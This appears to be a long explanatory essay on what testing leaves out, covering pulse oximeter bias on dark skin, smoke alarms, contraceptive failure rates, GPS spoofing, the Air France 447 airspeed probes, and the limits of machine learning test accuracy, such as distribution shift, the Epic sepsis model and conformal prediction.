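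for a Black patient and about 7 percent for a White patient, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The higher average alone would raise the risk from 7 to about 10 percent, and the wider scatter accounts for the rest. A dangerous error is in the tail of the curve, where a small shift makes a large proportional difference.

The best measurements of this effect in home devices come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had sent to covid-19 patients. The study collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients in intensive care and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on race. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for dark skin than for light skin. The NHS scheme told patients to seek medical help at a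 reading of 94 or less. When the true saturation was 92 or less, the reading was still above 94 in 1.2 to 26.9 percent of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2 percent for dark skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common for dark skin.

Other results on pulse oximeters are less alarming. In a study of 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco, the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) reports that the typical reading was 1.7 points too low and that dark skin raised readings by only half a point. But one in five readings was too high, and these were more common among patients with dark skin. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* examined a single device and found no clinically significant differences by skin colour.

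Part of the disagreement may come from differences between devices and patients. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* reports standard laboratory tests of eleven popular models. Five had errors above 3 points, and nine did worse on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Blood flow also affects accuracy. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* cites an experiment on volunteers with both dark skin and weak circulation in the finger, in which one brand missed dangerously low oxygen in 30.2 percent of readings and another in 7.9 percent. "Pulse oximeters are unreliable on dark skin" is therefore also incomplete, because the failure rate depends on the model, the saturation and the circulation.

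The bias can also affect diagnoses that depend on a drop in oxygen saturation. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Scoring by oxygen levels identified about 20 percent fewer of these events in Black participants than in White ones.

The FDA warned patients and doctors about skin pigment's effect on pulse oximeters in February 2021 and proposed stricter tests four years later. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (FDA, 2025) recommends testing on at least 150 volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The average error should differ between groups by less than 3.5 points at saturations up to 85 percent, and by less than 1.5 points above that. The proposal is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize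 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it is among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

The stricter test might not eliminate the problem, because a limit on the average error does not directly control how often an oximeter misses a patient in danger. Readings from the five British models differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points between dark and light skin, so some of the models might meet the proposed limit, yet they missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin.

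Changing the light source in pulse oximeters may do more. Benner and colleagues calculate that single-wavelength light sources would cut undetected low oxygen by 83 percent in Black patients and 65 percent in White patients, who also have melanin in their skin. This estimate extrapolates to skin with no melanin, but a small trial supports the principle. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a laser prototype showed almost no difference by skin colour.

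### Smoke alarms and burnt toast

Home smoke alarms use two main kinds of sensor. An ionization alarm contains a speck of radioactive americium, which charges the air between two metal plates so that a small current flows. Smoke particles capture the charge and reduce the current, and the alarm sounds. A photoelectric alarm shines a beam of light past a sensor that normally receives none of it. When smoke enters the alarm, it scatters some of the light onto the sensor, and the alarm sounds.

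Ionization and photoelectric alarms respond best to different fires. Flames produce huge numbers of very small particles, which capture charge well. Smouldering upholstery produces fewer, larger particles, which scatter light well. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology burned furniture in real homes in the early 2000s, ionization alarms responded somewhat sooner to flaming fires, while photoelectric alarms often responded considerably sooner to smouldering ones. Someone who falls asleep with a cigarette on the sofa may therefore need a photoelectric alarm.

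American alarms of both kinds were certified under the same standard, UL 217. For decades its test fires used materials such as paper, wood and flammable liquid, and its smouldering test used pine sticks on a hotplate. The most dangerous object in the living room is the sofa. Modern sofas, like modern mattresses, contain polyurethane foam, which burns faster than the test materials and gives off different smoke. An alarm could therefore pass every test without anyone having measured its response to burning foam.

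Designers of smoke alarms must balance missed detections against false alarms. Ionization alarms are especially sensitive to the small particles produced by frying and toasting, and many householders respond to the false alarms by removing the battery. In a randomized trial published in 2008, the epidemiologist Beth Mueller and her colleagues installed either ionization or photoelectric alarms in 761 homes in King County, Washington. After nine months, 20 percent of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5 percent of the photoelectric ones. The most common reason was a missing or disconnected battery.

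An alarm with the better sensor for flaming fires can give worse protection against them if it is more often out of action. Suppose a connected ionization alarm detects 99 percent of flaming fires in time and a connected photoelectric alarm detects 95 percent. If 20 percent of ionization alarms and 5 percent of photoelectric alarms are out of action, ionization alarms protect their owners in 79 percent of flaming fires and photoelectric alarms in 90 percent. A laboratory that tests only connected alarms would rank the ionization alarm higher.

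The revised UL 217 includes tests for both kinds of failure. Its new limits are levels of obscuration, the percentage of light that smoke blocks over one foot.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Flaming polyurethane foam | Sound before 5 percent per foot |
| Smouldering polyurethane foam | Sound before 12 percent per foot |
| Hamburgers under a grill | Stay silent until at least 1.5 percent per foot |

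At 12 percent per foot, smoke hides about 72 percent of the light from a lamp ten feet away, while at 1.5 percent it hides about 14 percent. The hamburger test makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by raising a smoke alarm's sensitivity. Many newer alarms use software that distinguishes kinds of smoke by how quickly the signal grows. Manufacturers had until the middle of 2024 to meet the new tests. Because alarms can stay on ceilings for ten years, many homes will have the older kind well into the 2030s.

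The National Fire Protection Association, an American body that writes fire codes, found that about 41 percent of home fire deaths in 2014–2018 occurred in homes with no smoke alarm, and 16 percent in homes where an alarm was present but did not operate. The death rate per reported fire was 55 percent lower in homes with working alarms than in homes without them, though other differences between the homes may explain part of the gap.

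### Contraceptives and the people who use them

The combined contraceptive pill contains two hormones that very dependably stop the ovaries from releasing eggs if a woman takes it on schedule. A condom is a physical barrier, and ISO 4074, the international standard for latex condoms, is mostly about that barrier. Laboratories fill samples with water to look for holes and inflate others with air until they burst. The sampling plan for holes is designed around a limit of 0.25 percent, or one condom in 400.

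Such tests indicate little about how many couples will have an unintended pregnancy. Researchers measure that with two failure rates. The perfect-use rate applies to people who use a method correctly every time. The typical-use rate applies to everyone who considers it their method, including those who sometimes forget a pill or don't use a condom. The following estimates for the United States, from the 2018 edition of the handbook *Contraceptive Technology*, give the percentage of women who become pregnant unintentionally in the first year.

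| Method | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Hormonal implant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Copper intrauterine device | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Injection every three months | 0.2 | 4 |
| Pill | 0.3 | 7 |
| Male condom | 2 | 13 |
| No method | 85 | 85 |

The contraceptive pill fails slightly less often than the copper IUD with perfect use, but almost nine times as often with typical use. The gap between a method's perfect-use and typical-use failure rates depends mostly on how much the user has to do. A doctor inserts an implant once and it works for years, whereas a woman on the pill has to remember to take it every day, including when she is ill or travelling.

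Typical-use rates come mainly from a national survey in which women report the contraceptive methods they used each month and any pregnancies. Many do not report abortions, so researchers correct for these using other sources. Perfect-use rates come mostly from clinical trials and should count only the pregnancies and time that fall within perfect use. Suppose a trial covers 1,000 woman-years, 700 of them perfect use, and seven pregnancies occur during perfect use. The perfect-use rate is 7 in 700, or 1 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 woman-years gives 0.7 percent, which is too low because it includes 300 woman-years of imperfect use. James Trussell, the demographer who compiled many of the standard estimates, found mistakes of this kind in published research.

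For most choices between contraceptives, the typical-use failure rate is the better guide because it counts pregnancies that follow missed pills. A woman choosing between a pill and an implant wants to avoid pregnancy, and she may forget a pill whichever rate the leaflet gives. Engineers who design cockpit controls allow for pilot error for the same reason. A manufacturer can still fairly object that a pill left in its packet has not failed. If the required function is to prevent ovulation in a woman who takes the tablet daily, forgetting one breaches the operating conditions.

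The "typical" rate is an average over very different users. Brooke Winner and colleagues followed 7,486 women and girls in the St. Louis area and reported in 2012 that those using the pill, a hormonal patch or a vaginal ring had 4.55 unintended pregnancies per 100 woman-years, against 0.27 for those with an implant or intrauterine device. Among users of the pill, patch or ring, those under 21 had almost twice the risk of older women, but age made no significant difference among users of implants and intrauterine devices. Even taken correctly, the pill is less reliable for the few women who also take the antibiotic rifampicin or some epilepsy drugs, which speed up the breakdown of its hormones.

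Over ten years, a constant yearly risk of 7 percent would add up to 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52 percent, compared with 3 percent for perfect use. The 52 percent figure is probably too high for women who stay on the pill that long. The most fertile or most forgetful women tend to become pregnant early and leave the group, so the failure rate among the rest falls with time, much as it did for vacuum tubes after the weak ones had burned out.

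### Satellite navigation and hostile signals

Each satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts its position and the time from an atomic clock. A receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite, and a timing error of a millionth of a second makes that distance wrong by 300 metres. Receivers have only cheap clocks, so they need signals from four satellites to calculate latitude, longitude, height and their own clock error.

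The U.S. government's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Standard* (2020) defines the performance that civilian users can expect, including a horizontal error of no more than 8 metres 95 percent of the time, as a worldwide average. For each satellite, the chance of a seriously wrong signal without a timely warning should be at most one in 100,000 in any hour. With 31 satellites, that allows about 2.7 such events a year.

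Inside GNSS's *New GPS Performance Document Gives Glimpses of L2C, L5, Expanded Constellation* explains that the GPS performance standard is expressed in terms of the broadcast signal and the design of the satellite constellation. The position accuracy it gives assumes a receiver working under good conditions. It excludes interference, reflections from buildings, some atmospheric effects, receiver faults and user mistakes. These exclusions are reasonable because the operator controls the satellites but not the conditions in which people use their receivers. However, they mean that the system can meet its standard even when a particular user can't get an accurate position.

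GPS has an excellent official record. According to *GPS Performance*, a study for the US Air Force concluded that the system met all the assertions examined for 2019. *2020 GPS SPS performance analysis* describes these as assertions that anyone with the right skills can check using an archive of GPS data. They would all still be met if an aircraft received a false position over the Black Sea.

A GPS signal is so weak when it reaches the ground, at about a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, that a jammer many kilometres away can drown it out with noise. A spoofer instead broadcasts counterfeit signals that cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position or time. Most large-scale interference with aircraft occurs near conflicts, where armed forces are trying to misdirect drones and missiles, and airliners are often not the intended target.

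The International Air Transport Association reported that losses of GPS signal on aircraft rose by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Six countries around the Baltic told the UN's aviation agency that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights over the region in the first four months of 2025, and more than a quarter of all flights there in April. These counts depend on how each organisation defines an affected flight, and most of the affected flights landed without incident.

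Some aircraft systems continue to use a corrupted time or position long after the aircraft has left the area, until mechanics reset them. The ground-proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, may sound a "pull up" alert when the aircraft is cruising safely at high altitude. Crews who have heard many false warnings may hesitate over a genuine one, or switch the system off, as householders do with smoke alarms.

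An adversary also undermines the usual way of calculating reliability. When nature or ordinary customers supply a system's inputs, engineers can estimate from past use how often it will meet one it handles wrongly. But an attacker who has found such an input can supply it every time. A receiver that mishandles one signal pattern in a billion will almost never fail on random noise, but it will fail whenever someone broadcasts that pattern. Years without an attack show only that nobody had both a reason and the means to attack.

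Defences therefore have to make attacks harder or limit the damage. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered digitally signed navigation messages, which let suitable receivers reject forged data. Signatures don't help against jamming, or against an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay. Airliners can also navigate by radio beacons on the ground and by inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation without any outside signal. But the error in an inertial position grows by about a mile every hour, and many countries had been closing beacons because GPS seemed to make them unnecessary.

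### Airspeed probes and ice crystals

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. Separate ports measure the still-air pressure around the aircraft. At low speeds, the airspeed is

v = √(2(p_t − p_s) / ρ),

where p_t is the pressure in the tube, p_s is the still-air pressure and ρ is the density of the air. Airliners use a more complicated version because air compresses at high speed. If ice blocks the opening while the tube's drain hole stays clear, p_t falls towards p_s and the displayed speed falls with it. Designers heat the probes to prevent this.

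On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals obstructed all three of its airspeed probes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system then rejected the airspeed data, as its designers had intended. The autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

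France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight after search teams recovered the recorders in 2011. According to its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the captain's display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. The displayed speed fell from about 275 to 60 knots, so by the simple formula the pressure difference had dropped to about a twentieth of its proper value. Having three probes gave no protection because the same cloud blocked them all, just as one flock of geese disabled both engines of Flight 1549.

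Certification rules at the time required the probes to withstand two sets of icing conditions, which FlightGlobal describes as continuous cloud up to 22,000 feet and down to −30 °C, and intermittent cloud up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Both sets covered water droplets that stay liquid below freezing, not ice crystals. Flight 447 was 5,000 feet above the higher limit, at an altitude where the standard temperature is about −54 °C. The BEA concluded that the criteria did not represent conditions at high altitude, and that experts knew too little about ice crystals to judge their effect on a probe.

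The conditions are unusual but not extremely rare. Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* explains that trade winds from the two hemispheres collide near the equator and carry warm, moist air above 30,000 feet, where ice crystals can quickly build up inside a probe. The blockage leaves no trace once the ice melts, which made earlier incidents harder to study.

There had been many such incidents before Air France Flight 447 crashed. The BEA examined thirteen of them on A330s and A340s in detail, and in every case the crew kept or regained control. By the rule of three, thirteen incidents without a crash cannot rule out a crash in about one in five such incidents, though an optimist could count them as thirteen successes. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had begun to replace the probes but had not yet reached this aircraft,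 and the European regulator had decided not to require the change.

The regulator's decision relied on the pilots. In a passage quoted in Electronic Design's *Air France 477 Crash Analysis*, the BEA calls the icing "known but misunderstood" and explains that the industry expected crews to diagnose the loss of airspeed quickly and follow a procedure. That expectation let safety engineers treat the loss as manageable rather than catastrophic. The crew of Flight 447 had not been trained to handle it manually at cruising altitude, and it took them completely by surprise.

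People still argue over whether the probes or the pilots caused the crash. The BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said at a seminar reported by the Flight Safety Foundation that the accident began with the probes but resulted "above all" from the crew losing awareness of their situation. For a passenger, the probes and the crew failed as one system. The probability of an accident is the probability that the probes ice up multiplied by the probability that the crew then mishandles the icing, and the industry had good figures for neither.

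Within months of the Flight 447 crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of probe the plane had used. In 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration extended its icing rules to cover ice crystals, and Europe adopted similar rules. Airlines also began training pilots to handle unreliable airspeed and stalls at high altitude.

### Sorting blind spots by cause

More testing of the same kind would have helped in some of these cases and not in others.

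| Cause | Case | What the usual test left out | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested users | Pulse oximeters | Enough people with dark skin | Results by group, better light sources |
| Competing failure types | Smoke alarms | False alarms from cooking | Limits on both failures |
| User behaviour | Contraceptives | Forgotten pills, unused condoms | Methods that need less from the user |
| Hostile interference | Satellite navigation | Jamming and counterfeit signals | Authentication, independent navigation |
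| Weather beyond the test | Airspeed probes | Ice crystals at high altitude | Wider test conditions, pilot training |

Untested users are in principle the easiest gap in testing to find, because they already exist and a manufacturer can recruit them. When they are left out, it is usually because including them costs too much or because nobody thought to ask. Testing an oximeter on ten thousand more light-skinned volunteers would have made the estimate of its overall error more precise without showing how well it worked on dark skin. Untested weather is a harder problem, because the conditions may not be known well enough to reproduce. Nobody had measured the ice crystals well enough to recreate them in a wind tunnel, so engineers had to do meteorological research before they could write a better test.

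Laboratory tests run by trained staff do not show how ordinary users behave, and that behaviour can change in response to the device. People disconnect an alarm because it is sensitive, for example. Attackers also respond to the design, but they do so in order to defeat it, and a successful defence encourages them to look for another weakness. A failure rate measured before users or attackers respond can therefore mislead even if the measurement was perfect.

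The categories overlap. Flight 447 involved both weather and pilots, and an ionization alarm without a battery belongs under both competing failures and user behaviour. Sorting failures this way is still useful because it shows which remedies can't work. Testing alarms on a wider range of fires will not stop people from removing the battery when the alarm goes off at every breakfast, and clearer instructions will not correct the colour of an LED.

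### When trust is still reasonable

A device known to fail in some circumstances is still worth using if the alternative is worse. An editorial on the British oximeter study, quoted in BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026), argued that doctors should understand the limits of oximetry, not abandon it. Without an oximeter, a patient at home would have to rely on breathlessness and skin colour, and some covid-19 patients had dangerously low oxygen without feeling short of breath.

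Trust in a technology is easier to justify when users can tell that they are in conditions where it is likely to fail. A pilot knows to use another navigation method when the GPS signal disappears, but may not when the GPS shows a plausible false position. An oximeter that reads 95% instead of 89% gives no sign of the error, but a doctor can see that a patient has darker skin and know in advance that the risk is higher.

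A user who knows the size of the error can compensate for it. In the model that Benner and colleagues use, a Black patient would need a reading of about 95.7 to have the same 7 percent risk of dangerously low oxygen as a White patient with a reading of 94. A hospital could therefore raise its threshold for ordering a blood test by about two points for Black patients. But this adjustment is based on averages over many devices and on race instead of measured skin tone, so it would be too large for some patients and too small for others. It would also send more people for an unnecessary and painful blood test. Raising the threshold for everyone would avoid sorting patients by race but would cause even more false alarms.

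The other protection is a backup that does not fail in the same circumstances. A second oximeter of the same type is little help to a patient with dark skin, whereas a blood sample doesn't depend on light passing through the skin. Inertial sensors can expose a false GPS position. Contraceptives show why the backup should fail independently. If couples used both the pill and condoms, and the two typical-use failure rates applied independently, about 0.07 × 0.13, or 0.9 percent, would have an unintended pregnancy in a year. Even then, this is only a rough estimate, because both rates already include the chance that a woman would not have conceived anyway. People who forget pills may also be the ones who forget condoms, and the combination would protect them much less than the multiplication suggests.

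## What a machine learning model's test accuracy leaves out

The two constants in a pulse oximeter's formula suit people who resemble the volunteers used to calibrate it. A machine learning model can have billions of such constants. Developers set them by fitting the model to examples, such as photographs with correct labels, and seldom know what any one constant does. The usual evidence that a model works is its test accuracy, the share of examples in a separate set that it labels correctly.

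### An average over one set of data

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains the standard theory. Developers collect examples, each with an input X (say, an email) and a correct label Y ("spam" or "not spam"), and assume that the examples are random draws from one probability distribution, P. The accuracy of a model f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new example from P.

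A test estimates that probability. If the developers chose the model without looking at the test examples, a standard inequality limits the chance that the result is off by ε or more:

Pr(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²).

With 10,000 test examples, the chance of being off by two percentage points or more is at most 0.07 percent.

A model's test accuracy can be misleadingly high if developers look at test results before choosing the model. Suppose they try 1,000 models that guess between two labels at random, and keep the one that does best on 100 test examples. It will typically score about 66 percent, although its true accuracy is 50 percent. Strictly speaking, developers can therefore use a test set only once. When a model is trained on much of the internet, the test questions may also be among its training examples.

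Even a flawless test measures accuracy only for draws from P. Suppose a model that finds pedestrians in camera images is right about 98 percent of daytime images and 80 percent of night images. If 5 percent of the test images show night scenes, the test accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 97.1 percent.

If half of a customer's images are taken at night, the model's accuracy will be 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80, or 89 percent. Errors rise from 29 to 110 per 1,000 images, although the model is the same. The payroll program had the same problem with corrections to past pay as this model has with night images.

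A bigger test with the same proportions of day and night images would not have shown the customer the problem, just as more light-skinned volunteers would not have revealed the oximeter's bias. Separate figures for day and night would have let the customer work out the right forecast, provided the test included enough images of each kind. If the test had only ten night images and the model got eight right, the model's accuracy at night could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. Someone with a single night image needs the night figure, as Buijsman's argument for a local measure of reliability implies.

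### How the data can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. The probability of an input x with the correct label y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

When the mix of inputs changes, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, if more of the images are taken at night, the correct label for one showing a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

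When a base rate changes, p(y) changes, while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. Suppose a screening model detects 90 percent of the people who have a disease and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of those who don't. In a clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, two alarms in three are genuine. In a town where 1 percent of people have it, the share is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15 percent.

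The accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5 to almost 95 percent, so it gives no hint that most alarms are now false.

The relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), can also change. Grote and colleagues give the example of covid-19, whose early symptoms became less useful for diagnosis as the virus mutated. A model that relied on those symptoms would misclassify patients with the same symptoms as those it had once classified correctly.

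These changes need different remedies. Developers can detect a new mix of inputs without any correct labels, by counting dark images, and a clinic that knows its local disease rate can redo the calculation above. If the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed, developers can detect it only by testing the model on fresh, correctly labeled examples. Sometimes the model itself causes the change, as when a forecast of an epidemic leads a government to order a lockdown that prevents the predicted cases.

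A model is especially vulnerable to distribution shift if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detects covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections. The collections differed in how much space the images showed above the shoulders, and the model used that difference. Test images from the same two collections could not expose the shortcut, because it worked as well on them.

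### Familiar objects in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how much the accuracy of image classifiers depends on an object's position and angle. They worked mainly with Inception-v3, a Google network that assigns each image one of 1,000 labels and had a test accuracy of 77 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights, from 36 ordinary viewpoints each. The network labelled 83 percent of these images correctly, so artificial images were not unusually hard for it to classify.

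They then gave each object random rotations and positions in front of the virtual camera. For the median object, the network correctly labelled only 3.09 percent of the images. In another experiment, they began with poses the network recognised and changed one measurement at a time. Tipping an object forwards or backwards by about 8 degrees was typically enough to make the network mislabel it.

Neither 83 nor 3 percent is a forecast of the network's accuracy on a road. The random poses included objects upside down and far from the camera, whereas nearly all school buses on a road are upright. If one bus in 10,000 lay on its side and the network missed every such bus, its average accuracy on buses would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. That average would not show the risk to passengers in a car approaching an overturned bus.

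AlexNet, an older network, mislabelled 99.9 percent of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence. This is weak evidence that the two networks share specific weaknesses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.7 percent of random poses. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, mislabelled 75.5 percent of the poses behind Inception-v3's high-confidence errors, but that figure is hard to interpret without YOLOv3's error rate on other random poses.

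After AlexNet had trained on unusual poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on new poses of those objects fell to 6.7 percent, but its error rate on seven objects it had not seen in training was still 89 percent.

Some later models do much better. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and newer models to choose between two labels for each image. People with unlimited time identified 98.9 percent of the rotated objects correctly. The best of five networks built only for vision scored 70.1 percent, and versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent. These scores are not comparable with Inception-v3's 3 percent, because Inception-v3 had 1,000 labels to choose from, while guessing between two labels gives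 50 percent. The researchers also picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network had mislabeled them, which made the test harder than a random sample of rotations.

A model that recognises a tilted bus may be unable to tell which way the bus is facing. Plummer (2026) reports in *Seeing Isn't Orienting* that 24 models that handle both images and text did little better than guessing on questions about how objects were oriented. Naming an object and judging its orientation are different required functions, so a high score on one is weak evidence about the other.

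### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model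 flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. About one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

Accuracy alone would have been misleading here. By these figures, the alarm was correct for about 80 percent of the stays, but a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93 percent.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the two AUC figures differed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. A model that detects what doctors have already noticed can do well by Epic's definition and still be of little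 help to them. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what the model was required to do, and a test on the same patients with Epic's definition might have given a much better figure.

Results at other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The pooled figure is therefore a poor forecast of performance at any one hospital.

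In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems that had made this adjustment, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

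The sepsis alarm still performed differently from place to place. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, it had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 4 percent of the visits without sepsis led to a false alarm, compared with 12 percent at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20 percent of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26 percent in Oregon, because sepsis was less common in Cleveland.

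The results may overstate how well the new version performs. Doctors saw its alerts, and may have responded by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that the study counted as signs of infection. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores too erratic at that stage. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

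### Conformal prediction

A classifier can output a set of labels instead of a single one, with a larger set when it is less certain. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues developed from the 1990s, guarantees how often such sets contain the correct label.

Suppose a classifier assigns a probability to every label, and 999 examples played no part in its training. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The 900th smallest score is q. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score would be q or less. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90 percent chance that it lands in the first 900 and the set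 contains the correct label.

In general, with n examples and a tolerated error rate α, q is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set of labels for the input X.

The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though a bad one will produce sets too large to be useful. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one distribution satisfy it, but distribution shift usually breaks it.

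The guarantee is also an average. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 92 percent of day images and 52 percent of night images. If 5 percent of the images are taken at night, the overall rate is the guaranteed 90 percent. If half of the images are later taken at night, it falls to 72 percent. Developers can calibrate day and night images separately to get 90 percent for both, but they have to think of the distinction in advance and know which group each image belongs to.

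### Other grounds for trusting a model

Grote and colleagues see threats to reliability at every stage of a model's development and use. During development, researchers have no widely accepted theory of when deep neural networks will work on new data. After release, the data can shift, or attackers can alter inputs in ways people cannot see. People using the model must also decide how much weight to give its output when they combine it with their own judgement.

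Inspecting what a model responds to can show things that test accuracy leaves out. Researchers who did this found that a classifier of wolves and huskies relied on snow in the background. But leading explanation tools can give wrong or conflicting explanations, so users also have to ask how reliable the tools are.

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán argues that users can be justified in believing a model's output without knowing how the model produced it. Like Goldman, he ties justification to a method that tends to produce good results. In his computational reliabilism, the signs of such a method come from outside the algorithm. These "reliability indicators" include the technical quality of the data and validation, the model's fit with established science, and its acceptance by scientific and other communities after debate.

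Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used ID photographs of about 730 people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police, and about 1,120 people without convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with random labels, it did no better than chance, which they took as evidence that overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán replies that high accuracy cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial features. The network would count as unreliable on an indicator such as fit with established science, since no accepted account of crime supports the inference.

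The example doesn't fully show that such indicators are needed. If the two groups of photographs differed in some irrelevant way, as the X-ray collections did, a test on photographs from a single source would expose the problem without any theory of crime. Established science is more useful when nobody can run such a test.

Grote and colleagues object that computational reliabilism assumes the field has settled standards for using a model, although new models often unsettle those standards. In criminal justice, for example, people disagree about how much judges should rely on an algorithm's risk estimates. Durán also leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators.

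Vandenburgh argues that reliability is not enough and that a model deserves trust only if its users can know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires the right answer for the right reason, so the X-ray model would not give its users knowledge even where most of its answers were right. Pan and colleagues likewise count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. A reliabilist can reply that a shortcut matters only if it reduces accuracy in actual use. That is a good reply for conditions in which someone has measured the accuracy, but in all others a known shortcut is a reason to expect errors.

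*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops a comparison with medicine that the philosopher Alex John London made in 2019. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work. A series of trials also establishes the dose, the timing and the kinds of patient for which a drug is useful. Ratti and Zuchowski propose documenting a machine learning model in the same way, by recording the conditions its developers built it for, its performance (including for subgroups) and its intended function. They draw on rules for reporting medical research on AI: SPIRIT-AI for trial plans, CONSORT-AI for trial results and TRIPOD+AI for prediction models.

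A well-known model for pneumonia patients shows why the function belongs on the list. It predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients intensively and most had survived. The prediction was accurate under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that kept the risk low.

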